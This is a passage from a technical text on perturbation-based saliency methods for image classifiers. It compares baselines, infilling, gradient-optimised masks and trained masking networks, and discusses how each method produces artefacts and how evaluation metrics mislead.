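In *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (2017), Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues made an early attempt at conditional replacement for images. They assumed that a pixel depends mainly on its close neighbours and that this dependence is the same everywhere in the image. This let them describe all small patches with one multivariate Gaussian distribution, which specifies the average value of each pixel in a patch and how strongly each pair of pixels varies together.

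Their procedure takes a patch of 10 by 10 pixels and a patch of 14 by 14 around it. It draws ten versions of the inner patch from the Gaussian, given the border between the two, and runs the classifier on each. If $p$ is the class probability for the original image and $\bar p$ is the average over the ten altered images, the score of the patch is the fall in the log odds:

$$\phi = \log_2\frac{p}{1-p} - \log_2\frac{\bar p}{1-\bar p}.$$

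If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.5, for example, the odds fall from 9:1 to 1:1 and the score is about 3.2. The procedure repeats this for every position in the image and gives each pixel the average score of the patches that contain it.

A pixel scores highly only if it matters for the class and is hard to predict from its neighbours. Zintgraf and colleagues compared Gaussian sampling with marginal replacement, which copies patches from the same position in other photographs. In a picture of a saxophone, marginal replacement gave high scores to pixels that were easy to predict from their neighbours, and Gaussian sampling did this much less. The evidence for this improvement consists of example saliency maps. The method took 20 to 70 minutes per image, depending on the classifier.

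Its main weakness is the Gaussian. The border is only two pixels wide, and *Efficient Image Evidence Analysis of CNN Classification Results* (2018) objects that the meaning of a small patch depends on the whole scene and that a Gaussian is a poor model of natural images. Yi and colleagues show the consequence with a photograph of a ptarmigan, a kind of grouse, that a classifier gave a probability of 0.44. Replacing part of the bird with Gaussian samples lowered the probability to 0.19, and replacing part of the background lowered it to 0.16. An attribution based on these drops would rank the background above the bird.

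Yi and colleagues kept the sampling but replaced the Gaussian with a neural network, PatchSampler, trained on the classifier's training images. It predicts an 8×8-pixel patch from the surrounding 24×24 area, giving a probability for each of the 256 values in each colour channel. On the ptarmigan photograph, changing the background made little difference with PatchSampler, and the deletion score improved from 0.007 to 0.002. Its average deletion score over 5,000 photographs was also better than the Gaussian's.

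### Infilling with a generative model

Larger generative models can use all of the remaining image. Chang and colleagues built an attribution method, FIDO, around CA-GAN, a network that other researchers had trained to fill in missing areas of photographs. FIDO gives each pixel a probability of being kept and uses these probabilities to draw random masks. CA-GAN fills the removed pixels, the classifier runs on the result, and gradient descent adjusts the probabilities. Their preferred version searches for the fewest original pixels that keep the classifier's confidence high. The final probabilities are the saliency map, which takes about a minute to compute.

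FIDO works with any baseline, which made it possible to compare six on 50,000 photographs. One of the six came from a variational autoencoder, an older kind of generative network.

| Baseline in FIDO | Localisation error | Saliency metric |
|---|---|---|
| Average colour | 53.1% | 0.836 |
| Blur | 51.6% | 0.766 |
| Random colours | 50.8% | 0.728 |
| Average of nearby kept pixels | 46.7% | 0.543 |
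| Variational autoencoder | 50.2% | 0.433 |
| CA-GAN | 57.0% | −0.021 |

Lower is better in both columns, but they rank CA-GAN differently. Localisation error is the share of images in which a box around the salient pixels overlaps too little with a hand-drawn box around the object. CA-GAN had the highest localisation error of the six, barely below the 59.7% from using the entire image as the box. Chang and colleagues respond that its maps pick out small, informative regions, sometimes outside the object, such as the net around a fish. Their argument has merit because overlap with a hand-drawn box measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

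The saliency metric is computed by cropping each photograph to the box around the salient pixels, enlarging the crop to full size and running the classifier on it. The score is the logarithm of the crop's share of the image, with that share set to at least 0.05, minus the logarithm of the class probability, so lower scores are better. CA-GAN's crops were small for the confidence they produced, and the hand-drawn boxes scored 0.392. This shows that CA-GAN's maps find compact regions from which the classifier can recognise the object, but the classifier may also have relied on other regions when it had the whole photograph.

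Agarwal and Nguyen used the same infilling network to replace the baseline in occlusion, LIME, and a method that searches for a mask by gradient descent, leaving the methods otherwise largely unchanged. On ImageNet, the deletion score improved from 0.200 to 0.177 for occlusion, from 0.136 to 0.117 for LIME, and from 0.153 to 0.131 for the mask search. Their deletion test replaced removed pixels with zero (grey), as ordinary occlusion and LIME do, so it should have favoured the grey versions of those two methods. On a second dataset of images of places, occlusion with grey patches scored 0.256, worse than a random saliency map at 0.215, while occlusion with infilling scored 0.194.

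They traced part of the gain to regions that should not matter. In 1,000 photographs, they slid a patch over areas outside the object's bounding box, and the class probability changed by 0.09 on average when the patch was grey and by 0.04 when it was infilled. Infilling also made LIME's maps more consistent across random samples of masks, although grey was more consistent for images of birds and medium-sized objects.

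The quality of the fill depends on which part of the image is missing. When Agarwal and Nguyen removed the bird, the inpainting network produced a believable background. When they kept the bird and removed the background, it pasted feathers and beaks into the scene, because its training had not taught it to build a background from an object. They blame this for FIDO's weaker results in their tests, since FIDO keeps the object and fills in the rest. Chang and colleagues had chosen that direction because searching for a region to delete produced more artefacts, as small distortions can be enough to push an image towards one of the 999 other classes.

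Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, also object that infilling is slow, that an image that looks natural to people may still be off-distribution, and that infilling replaces features instead of removing them. They keep the simple baselines and use an anomaly detector to estimate how likely each altered image is to belong to the original data. They multiply the classifier's output by this estimate, which gives unlikely images less influence on the saliency map. How slow infilling is depends on the method. Agarwal and Nguyen's network takes 0.2 seconds per fill, so LIME's usual 1,000 samples need a little over three minutes.

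Yi and colleagues instead object that CA-GAN always gives the same fill for the same hole, so it cannot supply the average that conditional replacement needs. When they replaced PatchSampler with CA-GAN in their own method, the deletion scores became slightly worse, even though CA-GAN's fills look realistic.

### Removing information without making the image strange

*Back to the Baseline* sets two requirements for a baseline: it should remove information, and it should not push the image off-distribution. To measure removal, the researchers tracked how far the network's logits, the raw class scores that it converts into probabilities, fall as the baseline gradually replaces the image. To measure strangeness, they used the activations $h$ of an inner layer of the network and calculated the distance from the altered image $x'$ to the nearest training example:

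$$d(x') = \min_j \left\| h(x') - h(x_j) \right\|.$$

None of the eleven baselines tested, which included single colours, noise, shuffled pixels and images with scrambled frequencies, did well on both measures, because the two aims described earlier conflict. However, the measures are not fully independent. A patch that merely confuses the network can also lower the logits, so some of the apparent removal of information may be an artefact.

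The researchers concluded that what counts as an empty image depends on the network, and in *Back to the Baseline* they generate one for each network. A Fourier transform expresses an image as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which sets the position of its crests. They fix the magnitudes $r$ at the average for the dataset, so that the image has the same mix of coarse and fine patterns as typical photographs. Only the phases $\varphi$ can change. An inverse Fourier transform $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns magnitudes and phases into an image, and the network processes it as far as its penultimate layer. Gradient descent then adjusts the phases to bring that layer's activations as close to zero as possible:

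$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi} \left\| h\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\big) \right\|^2, \qquad b = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi^*}).$$

The last layer multiplies these activations by weights and adds a constant for each class. If the activations are all zero, only the constants remain, so nothing in the image counts for or against any class. To remove a region of a photograph, one replaces it with the same region of $b$.

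This baseline achieved a better compromise than the other eleven, partly by construction: an image with zero activations has very low logits, and its distance $d$ is the size of the smallest activation vector in the training data. The procedure makes only the complete image neutral. A piece of it inside a photograph of a dog still has edges, and the network may react to them. The optimisation may also stop short of the best solution, and it requires access to the network's internals. The image differs greatly between networks, so their attributions are no longer relative to the same baseline.

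### The husky in the snow

*Back to the Baseline* bases its case against infilling on an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, in which a classifier tells huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. Suppose an attribution correctly ranks the snow first. Infilling a removed patch of snow produces more snow, so the output stays the same. Infilling the area where the dog was also produces snow, which adds to the evidence the classifier was using. The snow therefore appears unimportant, and a correct attribution fails the deletion test. For the same reason, a diffusion model, a newer type of image generator, can rebuild much the same scene from two very different masks, so both masks get the same deletion score.

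The researchers infer that a baseline for testing attributions should not depend on the image. Their example is convincing for cases where the classifier relies on the removed content and the surroundings reveal what it was. Infilling is therefore an unreliable way to test whether a classifier uses the background.

The snow example is a weaker argument against infilling in general. A score of zero for a patch of snow is correct in one sense, because the rest of the scene already shows that the patch is snow. A grey patch would lower the output, but it might do so even on a snowy field that the classifier ignores, as Agarwal and Nguyen's patches outside the object suggest. Infilling also directly shows what the classifier would do if the object were absent, which people often want to know. Chang and colleagues accept that infilling can be only as good as the generative model, but they expected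 such models to improve. *Back to the Baseline* also leaves room for better ones.

In the husky's case, patches from other photographs will sometimes replace the snow with grass or pavement, and sometimes with other snow. If the output falls for grass or pavement but stays level for snow, the classifier is probably using the snow and not just reacting to the edges of the patch.

### Matching the baseline to the purpose

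| Purpose | Baseline | Sign that the choice has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A quick first saliency map | Average colour, then two or three other colours | The top regions change with the colour |
| Finding out whether fine texture matters | Blur | Confidence stays high after blurring the whole image |
| Scoring many images cheaply | Interpolation from neighbours, with noise | Large holes leave smooth patches |
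| Predicting the output if an object were absent | Infilling of the object | The fill contains parts of the object |
| Testing for reliance on the background | Patches from other photographs, or the model-specific baseline | Covering any region at all lowers the output |
| Comparing several attributions for one network | The model-specific baseline and at least one other | The ranking holds for only one baseline |

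A simple way to check a fixed baseline is to run the classifier on an image made entirely of it. The output should be spread thinly over the classes, but in *Back to the Baseline*, a ResNet-50 confidently assigned a class to several such images. If the classifier labels a grey image "maze", then covering part of a dog with grey adds evidence for "maze", and the score for "dog" will include that effect.

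Infilling has no image of this kind, because with everything removed there is nothing left to fill from. One can instead cover regions that should not matter, such as a corner of empty sky, and see how much the output changes. One can also check the labels the classifier gives the altered images. If it labels photographs of dogs, nails and freight cars all as jigsaw puzzles, the replacement is determining the output.

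## Finding a mask by gradient descent

A sliding grey square shows only the effect of hiding one small region at a time. If a classifier can recognise a dog from either its face or its tail, covering only one of them may barely change the output. Trying every combination of regions would take far too long, but gradient descent makes the search manageable. It calculates how a neural network's output would respond to a small change in each mask value, adjusts all the values at once, and repeats.

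### Meaningful perturbation

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, introduced this approach for saliency maps. Their method, meaningful perturbation, can use any of three removal operators. The constant operator blends removed pixels with an average colour, and the noise operator blends them with random values. With the blur operator, the mask controls the amount of blur at each pixel. Write $x(u)$ for the colour of pixel $u$, $m(u)$ for the mask there, and $g_\sigma$ for weights that follow a Gaussian curve of width $\sigma$. The new colour of the pixel is

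$$\sum_v g_{\sigma(u)}(v-u)\,x(v), \qquad \sigma(u) = \sigma_0\,(1-m(u)).$$

The blur width is zero where the mask is 1, so the pixel keeps its colour, and $\sigma_0$ where the mask is 0. Fong and Vedaldi set $\sigma_0$ to 10 pixels. Their printed formula mistakenly has $m(u)$ instead of $1-m(u)$, which would blur the pixels the mask is supposed to keep.

The deletion objective looks for the smallest region whose removal lowers the class score $f$, and the preservation objective looks for the smallest region that keeps the score high:

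$$\min_m\; \lambda\|1-m\|_1 + f(R(x,m)), \qquad \min_m\; \lambda\|m\|_1 - f(R(x,m)).$$

Here $\|1-m\|_1$ is the total amount deleted, $\|m\|_1$ is the total amount kept, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the size penalty. The two objectives can give different maps for the same photograph. If the photograph shows two dogs and either is enough for the label "dog", a preservation mask can keep just one, but a deletion mask must remove both.

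Fong and Vedaldi found that the deletion objective on its own produces artefacts, so they added two safeguards:

$$\min_m\; \lambda_1\|1-m\|_1 + \lambda_2\sum_u \|\nabla m(u)\|_\beta^\beta + \mathbb{E}_\tau\big[f(R(x_\tau, m))\big].$$

The middle term, the total-variation penalty, sums the absolute differences between neighbouring mask values, each raised to the power $\beta$, so it is larger for a ragged mask than for a smooth one. In the last term, $x_\tau$ is the image shifted by a small random offset $\tau$. This jitter prevents the mask from depending on exact alignment with the pixels.

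In the published settings, the mask has 28 by 28 cells. The method enlarges it eightfold to the size of the image, smooths it, and blurs the image where the mask is low. Adam, a common form of gradient descent, takes 300 steps to reduce the probability that the network GoogLeNet assigns to the target class. The weights are $\lambda_1 = 10^{-4}$ and $\lambda_2 = 10^{-2}$, and the exponent $\beta$ is 3. The search starts from a disc in the centre of the image, just large enough to remove nearly all the class score.

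Anyone can check the result by editing the photograph. For a picture of a truck, another attribution method highlighted the rear bumper, but blurring a box over the bumper raised the truck's score from 0.717 to 0.850. Blurring a box in the region that meaningful perturbation picked out lowered the score sharply. For a picture labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask covered a spoon instead of the jar of sauce, and blurring each by hand confirmed that the spoon mattered more.

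### Why an optimiser finds artefacts

An occlusion grid puts its squares in the same positions for every classifier, so it triggers an artefact only by chance. Gradient descent uses the classifier's responses to choose the mask, and the deletion objective rewards any fall in the score, whether the score falls because information was lost or because the classifier reacted to a strange input.

Small effects of the replacement can add up to a large change in the class score. Suppose that deleting any one of the 784 cells in a 28 by 28 mask shifts the score by 0.002, up or down with equal chance, purely because of the replacement, and that these shifts add. A random mask that deletes half of the cells would typically change the score by about 0.04, because most of the shifts cancel, but a mask that deletes only the cells with downward shifts would lower it by almost 0.8. The gradient identifies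 those cells. Much the same calculation produces adversarial examples, which are images with small changes computed to make a classifier fail.

Fong and Vedaldi show two failures of their own method. In a photograph of a cup, the optimised mask had structured swirls along the rim, and the classifier stopped recognising the cup. That run used penalties ten times weaker than the published ones. In another photograph, a search with the constant operator left a pole in place and put sharp marks in the sky. That search used the published penalty weights but targeted the five most likely classes instead of one. Fong and Vedaldi note that such artefacts are easier to create with constant colours and noise than with blur, because constant colours and noise allow sharp contrasts.

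In *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019) tested whether an optimiser with no penalty on the mask could create evidence for a class that a photograph did not show. Starting from a plain grey image, the optimiser could restore any amount of each pixel of the photograph, separately for red, green and blue. It succeeded for all 1,000 photographs on each of four networks. In one case, just by fading pixels towards grey, it turned a photograph of an agama, a kind of lizard, into an image that the classifier labelled "limousine" with a probability of 1.

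### What the penalties cost

The following illustrative calculation uses the published weights and two masks. The first mask deletes eight isolated cells completely. The second deletes an 11-by-11 block of cells, and the deletion fades to nothing around the block in four equal steps.

Each isolated cell differs by 1 from each of its four neighbours, which makes 32 differences in total, so the total-variation penalty is $0.01 \times 32 \times 1^3 = 0.32$. The smooth patch has 224 differences, but each is only 0.25, so its penalty is $0.01 \times 224 \times 0.25^3 = 0.035$. If we count partly deleted cells in proportion, the patch deletes the equivalent of 201 cells.

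| | Eight isolated cells | Smooth patch |
|---|---|---|
| Area penalty | 0.0008 | 0.020 |
| Total-variation penalty, exponent 3 | 0.32 | 0.035 |
| Both penalties together | 0.32 | 0.055 |
| Both penalties with an exponent of 1 | 0.32 | 0.58 |

The area penalty alone would be 25 times smaller for the isolated cells than for the patch. The total-variation penalty reverses the order, but only because of its exponent. A drop from 1 to 0 in a single step adds 1 to the penalty, whereas four steps of 0.25 add about 0.06 in total. With an exponent of 1, both would add the same amount, and the patch would have the larger penalty because its border is longer.

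The penalty discourages artefacts but does not rule them out. Suppose the isolated cells trigger an artefact that lowers the class probability to 0, for an objective of 0.32. If the smooth patch covers the object and lowers the probability to 0.1, its objective is about 0.16, which is better than that of the isolated cells. But if the object is hard to hide and the patch lowers the probability only to 0.4, its objective is about 0.46, which is worse. The same weights can therefore give a sensible map for one photograph and marks in the sky for another.

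### Fixing the area

The weights also make the map hard to interpret, since they trade a probability against an area and a measure of roughness, which have no common unit. With different weights the search returns a different mask, and nothing in the objective says which is right. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, therefore fix the area and the smoothness in advance and optimise only the score:

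$$m_a = \arg\max_{m \in \mathcal{M},\ \|m\|_1 = a|\Omega|} f(R(x,m)).$$

Here $|\Omega|$ is the number of pixels, $a$ is the fraction to keep and $\mathcal{M}$ is a set of smooth masks. They solve this for several areas, from 5% to 80% of the image, and look for the smallest at which the score matches the whole photograph's. They call the resulting mask an extremal perturbation.

To hold the area fixed, the method sorts the mask values and compares them with an ideal list of zeros and ones. Suppose an image has four pixels, the target area is half the image, and the current mask values are 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1. The ideal list is 0, 0, 1, 1, and the squared differences add up to 0.26. The optimiser reduces this sum while raising the score, which pushes the mask towards the right area and its values towards 0 or 1. The sum also has a weight, which is so large that its exact value hardly affects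 the result.

For smoothness, the method builds the mask from an auxiliary mask $\bar m$ and a rounded bump $k$ with a height of 1:

$$m(u) = \max_v\; k(u-v)\,\bar m(v).$$

Ordinary smoothing averages neighbouring values, so a single 1 among zeros would shrink to a small fraction. Taking the maximum instead keeps it at 1 and surrounds it with a soft disc. The mask can never change more steeply than the bump used to smooth it, so isolated cells are impossible.

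Fong and colleagues state that no mask smaller than the extremal one could produce as high a score. This is true only among masks as smooth as theirs, since a scattered mask could be smaller, and only if the optimiser has found the best smooth mask. They also report that, below the extremal size, the score rose consistently with the area for 98.45% of ImageNet validation images, and they infer that the network usually accumulates evidence steadily. The figure probably overstates how often this happens because, with the areas they list for their experiments, an image whose extremal mask covers 10% of it has only one smaller area to check and so passes automatically.

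In one example, keeping about 15% of a photograph of a porcupine and blurring the rest gave a higher "porcupine" score than keeping the whole image. The rest of the scene may lower the score, or the blur itself may raise it. Fixing the area of the kept region does not distinguish between these explanations.

### Limiting the network's internal activity

Wagner and colleagues left the mask free to vary from pixel to pixel and put the restriction inside the network. Each neuron has an activation, a number that roughly indicates how strongly some feature is present at some position. Their method, FGVis, first runs the original image and records the activation $h_i(x)$ of every neuron $i$. The masked image $x'$ should then satisfy

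$$0 \le h_i(x') \le h_i(x) \quad \text{if } h_i(x) \ge 0,$$

with the inequalities reversed for negative activations. A neuron that responds to car windows, and is silent on a photograph of a lizard, should stay silent on every masked version of that photograph.

FGVis applies the rule during backpropagation. If a neuron's activation has left its permitted range, FGVis sets the gradient through that neuron to zero, so the neuron doesn't affect the next update to the mask. FGVis doesn't change the network, which can take the final masked image as an ordinary input.

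With this rule, the search for an absent class succeeded for 0.2% of photographs on one network and for none on the other three, down from 100%. This is strong evidence that the rule stops the optimiser from creating features. It protects less well against masks that destroy features by changing only a few pixels, because the rule still allows activations to fall. For example, a few grey pixels that interrupt an outline could reduce a neuron's activation.

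Wagner and colleagues report a deletion score of 0.064 for FGVis on a ResNet-50, compared with 0.108 for RISE. The deletion test favours FGVis because the method finds masks by lowering the class probability while deleting as few pixels as possible, which is close to what the test measures. Their colour experiment is more persuasive. FGVis kept the yellow of school buses but mostly the edges of minivans, which suggested that colour matters only for the buses. They then swapped the colour channels of the original, unmasked photographs. Only 8.3% of the school buses kept their label, compared with 83.3% of the minivans.

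### Changing the direction of the search

Even a well-designed objective is useful only if the search finds a good solution, and gradient descent can stop at a mask that no small change improves although a much better one exists elsewhere. Qi, Khorram and Li (2019), in *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients*, point out that the lowest class score is roughly known in advance. It occurs when the mask is zero everywhere and only the baseline remains. Their method, I-GOS, uses this to choose a better direction. Where meaningful perturbation takes the gradient of the score at the current mask, I-GOS averages it over $S = 20$ points between the current mask and the empty one:

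$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \frac{\partial f\big(R(x, \tfrac{s}{S}m)\big)}{\partial m}.$$

I-GOS applies the idea of integrated gradients to the mask instead of the image. The area and total-variation penalties still use their ordinary gradients. I-GOS adds fresh noise to the image at each of the 20 points along the integration path. At every optimization step, it tries a large change to the mask first and shrinks it until the objective falls far enough.

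With the same penalty weights, I-GOS reached an average objective of 0.224, while ordinary gradient descent stopped at 0.335. Two programs that minimise the same objective can therefore return different saliency maps, so a published map should come with the optimiser's settings as well as the baseline. I-GOS was also faster, taking about 6 seconds per full-resolution map compared with 17 for gradient descent.

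Qi and colleagues then removed the safeguards in turn, using a mask with one value for every pixel of a 224 by 224 image.

| Version of I-GOS | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.034 | 0.525 |
| Without the total-variation penalty | 0.031 | 0.371 |
| Without added noise | 0.056 | 0.419 |

Without the total-variation penalty, the deletion score improved slightly but the insertion score fell sharply. Choosing by deletion score alone would have favoured the version with more artefacts. Qi and colleagues attribute the gap to artefacts that can lower the class score by disturbing pixels that hold little evidence, whereas restoring only those pixels to a blurred image does not bring the object back. They conclude that a high insertion score is a sign of a mask free of artefacts.

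Even with its safeguards, I-GOS sometimes fails. In one case, the insertion curve stayed flat until nearly every pixel was back in place. Qi and colleagues found that mask optimisation usually works badly when the classifier is wrong or gives the class a probability below 0.01.

### The same output by another route

*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and McMillan, 2025) found that masks optimised directly for insertion contain artefacts, so insertion is not a reliable sign that a mask is free of them. The paper's optimiser, EQO, searches for five nested masks that keep between 10% and 90% of the image. Each mask maximises the class score for its size, and EQO ranks the pixels by the average of the five. At every step it fills the removed pixels with a new random colour, so the masks cannot adapt to one baseline.

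EQO had by far the highest insertion scores in the comparison. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, it scored 0.849, while the best established method scored 0.566. But its maps were scattered specks. In a test on another network, the largest connected patch contained only 2.4% of the top-ranked pixels.

Zhang and McMillan suspected that the masked images produced the right label through parts of the network that had little to do with the original prediction. They call this pathway rerouting. To test for it, they looked at a late layer of the network, which has 2,048 channels in a ResNet-50, each a group of neurons that respond to the same feature at different positions. For each original photograph, they switched off the channel whose loss lowered the class probability most, then the next, until the probability had halved. They repeated the insertion test with those channels switched off and calculated

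$$\rho = \frac{\text{insertion score with the channels off}}{\text{insertion score with the channels on}}.$$

If the network's output on the masked images depends on the same channels as on the original, $\rho$ should be low. If the network reaches the label in another way, most of the score should remain. The table shows the results for the ResNet-50. VM and IBM are two versions of a remedy that Zhang and McMillan propose.

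| Method | Insertion | Deletion | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.480 | 0.125 | 0.382 |
| Extremal perturbation | 0.516 | 0.149 | 0.408 |
| EQO | 0.849 | 0.207 | 0.822 |
| EQO with VM | 0.590 | 0.121 | 0.422 |
| EQO with IBM | 0.626 | 0.093 | 0.458 |

On VGG16, an older convolutional network, $\rho$ was 0.793 for EQO and at most 0.424 for every other method. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen channels in VGG16 left the scores almost unchanged, so the difference depends on which channels are switched off.

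A second test started with a completely black image and ran EQO with each of the other ImageNet classes as the target. EQO succeeded for 92.8% to 100% of the classes on five convolutional networks, and for 99.5% on a vision transformer. This is possible because the mask blends the black image with the average colour, which can create patterns in the shades between them. Since the image contained no evidence for any class, the optimiser must have created these patterns.

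The remedy, ClipGrad, resembles FGVis but blocks different updates. FGVis ignores a neuron once its activation has left the permitted range, even if the next update would bring it back. VM, the stricter version of ClipGrad, blocks only updates that would move an activation further from its value on the original image. IBM, the looser version, blocks only increases in neurons that were inactive on the original. Both reduced success on the black image to 0.4% or less on every network where Zhang and McMillan tried them, but they also lost much of EQO's advantage in insertion.

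The case that EQO creates artefacts is strong, but $\rho$ needs careful interpretation. Switching off a channel replaces its activation with zero, which is itself a baseline inside the network and may put later layers in a state that never occurs in normal use. Zhang and McMillan acknowledge this and report that using the average activation instead can give ratios above 1. A high $\rho$ may also partly reflect excess confidence. EQO pushes the class score as high as it can, so some of the probability might remain after important channels are switched off, even without a completely different route through the network.

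Their checks also disagree in places, so a low $\rho$ is not enough to show that a map is free of artefacts. A third version of ClipGrad had a $\rho$ of only 0.424 on VGG16, yet it produced the requested class from a black image 95.2% of the time. On the vision transformer, where the researchers removed image patches instead of channels, EQO's ratio of 0.453 was slightly lower than those of two established methods.

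Hase and colleagues' objection to retraining applies here too, because the classifier really does give the masked image that label, whatever features it uses. But someone who asks why the classifier recognised a particular photograph wants to know about its computation on that photograph. The mask doesn't explain that computation if the masked image gets its label from features that played little part in it.

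### Evidence that smooth masks miss

Smoothness seems to prevent much of this. Extremal perturbation also optimises a class score, yet its $\rho$ was close to that of RISE, which does no optimisation. However, a smooth mask cannot represent fine or scattered evidence. In the penalty calculation above, the eight isolated cells would incur a penalty of 0.32 even if each contained a small bleed in a photograph of a retina and the classifier relied on all eight. The penalty depends only on the shape of the mask, so it is the same for real spots and artefacts. A smooth mask with a lower penalty might cover a large area of healthy retina or leave out some of the bleeds.

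Wagner and colleagues designed FGVis partly for retinal photographs, and compared its maps with lesions that four experts had marked in 89 images. FGVis detected small red dots, which may cover only a few pixels, in 86% of the images that contained them, compared with 50% for an earlier method with coarser maps. A map must be fine enough to show such small lesions to reveal whether the classifier uses them, but agreement with experts does not prove that the map is faithful.

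Fong and Vedaldi noticed that meaningful perturbation gave poor maps for very small objects, and they blamed the two penalties. Thin objects cause similar trouble. Qi and colleagues used full-resolution masks for a daddy longlegs, whose legs were only a few pixels wide. The mask showed the whole legs only when noise was added, perhaps because without it, breaking each leg at one point was enough to disrupt the classification. Noise made little difference on a 28 by 28 mask, since a coarse mask already excludes most artefacts.

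Smooth masks also fail when relevant and irrelevant patterns overlap. A mask that keeps a frog's outline also keeps the grass behind it. Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*, avoid this by masking patterns instead of pixels. Their method, ShearletX, rewrites the image as a sum of shearlets, which are short wave-like strokes of different sizes, positions and directions. If $T$ is the transform that gives the strength of each stroke, the method solves

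$$\max_m\; \mathbb{E}_n\Big[f\big(T^{-1}(m \odot T(x) + (1-m)\odot n)\big)\Big] - \lambda_1\|m\|_1 - \lambda_2\big\|T^{-1}(m\odot T(x))\big\|_1,$$

where $n$ is random noise that replaces the removed strokes. The first penalty keeps the number of strokes small, and the second keeps the resulting picture mostly empty. Neither requires neighbouring pixels to share a mask value, so the mask can keep the edge of the frog and drop a blade of grass that crosses it.

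Kolek and colleagues define an artefact as an edge in the masked image that the original does not contain. They prove that masking shearlets cannot create such an edge in an idealised image with unlimited resolution. This rules out the swirls and sky marks that Fong and Vedaldi found, at least in the ideal case. But the guarantee applies only to the finished picture, and the classifier sees a version with noise in place of the masked shearlets. An image that contains only real edges can still be off-distribution if most of the scene is missing, and the classifier may react to that. Kolek and colleagues accept off-distribution inputs deliberately. They decided against infilling because, as in the husky example, the fill can restore what the classifier was using.

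When the evidence may be small, one can run the search at both a coarse and a fine resolution. A region that appears only in the fine map may be real detail or an artefact. One can check by repeating the fine search, with the same settings, for a class that the photograph does not show. If the search still produces that class, it can create evidence that is not in the photograph under those settings, and the extra detail in the first map needs independent support, such as the colour swap provided for the school buses.

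## Masks from trained networks and from evolutionary search

Finding a mask by gradient descent requires a new search for every image and access to the classifier's internal calculations. A developer who wants saliency maps for thousands of images can instead train a second network, called a masker, to output masks directly. Someone who can only submit inputs and read outputs, as with many commercial services, can search for a mask by trial and error.

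### A network that outputs masks

In *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, Dabkowski and Gal (2017) trained a masking model that processes more than a hundred photographs per second on a standard graphics card. They used the classifier's gradients to train it, but the finished model works without the classifier.

The masker receives a photograph and the name of a class. It is a U-Net, a design that reduces an image to a coarse grid of features and then rebuilds the detail in steps. The first half is a ResNet-50 with fixed weights from earlier training on ImageNet. If $h_{ij}$ is the list of features in one cell of its coarsest grid, and $c$ is a list of numbers that the masker learns for the class, the masker replaces $h_{ij}$ with

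$$h_{ij}\,\sigma(h_{ij}^\top c),$$

where $\sigma$ converts the match between the two lists into a number between 0 and 1. Cells that do not match the class fade out. The second half of the network then doubles the resolution several times, adding finer features from the ResNet at each step. The final mask has a quarter of the photograph's resolution in each direction and is smoothly enlarged to full size.

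Training adjusts the masker to reduce a loss with four terms:

$$L(m) = \lambda_1\,\mathrm{TV}(m) + \lambda_2\,\bar m - \log f(R(x,m)) + \lambda_3\, f(R(x,1-m))^{\lambda_4}.$$

The first term penalises rough masks and the second penalises large ones, where $\bar m$ is the average mask value. The third and fourth combine the preservation and deletion objectives of meaningful perturbation. Dabkowski and Gal wanted both objectives because either one alone can mislead. In a photograph of several seals, for example, part of one seal's face was enough to keep the classifier over 90% confident.

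The exponent $\lambda_4$ is 0.3 and $\lambda_3$ is 5. With these values, lowering the probability after removal from 0.01 to 0.001 reduces the loss by 0.63, compared with 0.045 without the exponent, so training still pushes the masker to remove the last traces of the object.

The other two weights, which the paper gives as $\lambda_1 = 10$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.001$, may not reproduce its results. Total variation here is the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels. A mask that keeps a square of 100 by 100 pixels and fades out over four pixels at the border has a total variation of about 100, which would add 1,000 to the loss at a weight of 10. The other terms would rarely exceed 10, so training would favour a masker that keeps every photograph whole, yet the masks in the paper are sharp. If the two weights were exchanged, the square would add 0.1 for total variation and 2 for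 size, which is far more plausible. Either the paper lists the weights in the wrong order or the program scales the terms differently from the formula.

### Precautions against artefacts

Dabkowski and Gal note that every replacement adds evidence of its own. A green patch, for example, may look like grass and raise the probability of animals that often stand on grass, such as giraffes. They also show a mask that changes a photograph of a tabby cat almost invisibly but stops the classifier from recognising the cat.

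Dabkowski and Gal's main precaution is to vary the baseline at random throughout training. Half of the time they strongly blur the removed region, and otherwise they replace it with a random colour with added noise. They report that this greatly improved the masks.

They also expected the masker itself to give some protection against adversarial masks, because a single masker has to produce good masks for 250,000 training images, whereas gradient descent fits a mask to the peculiarities of one image. They concede that the masker could in theory still learn adversarial masks. The risk seems greatest for reactions that a classifier has to many images, such as a ResNet's tendency to label blacked-out photographs "crossword puzzle".

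When training always supplied the correct class name, the masker ignored it and highlighted the most prominent object. Dabkowski and Gal therefore supplied a false class 30% of the time and applied only the size penalty in those cases, which trained the masker to return an empty mask for an absent class. Requesting a mask for an absent class is a useful test when gradient descent produces the mask, but here an empty mask shows only that this part of the training worked. The masker might still exaggerate the evidence for a class that is present.

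### What the masker's results show

On ImageNet, with GoogLeNet as the classifier, the masker had a localisation error of 36.9%, compared with 43.1% for meaningful perturbation and 46.3% for a box in the centre of every image. Dabkowski and Gal also introduced the saliency metric that Chang and colleagues later used to compare baselines. The metric uses a cropped image instead of a masked one so that replaced pixels cannot affect the score. Lower scores are better, and the masker's 0.318 was close to the 0.284 for hand-drawn boxes.

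A crop is still an altered input, however. In the paper's published NIPS 2017 reviews, one reviewer pointed out that enlarging a crop changes the object's size and proportions. A classifier that recognises objects only at familiar sizes may fail to recognise the object in a crop that contains all the necessary evidence.

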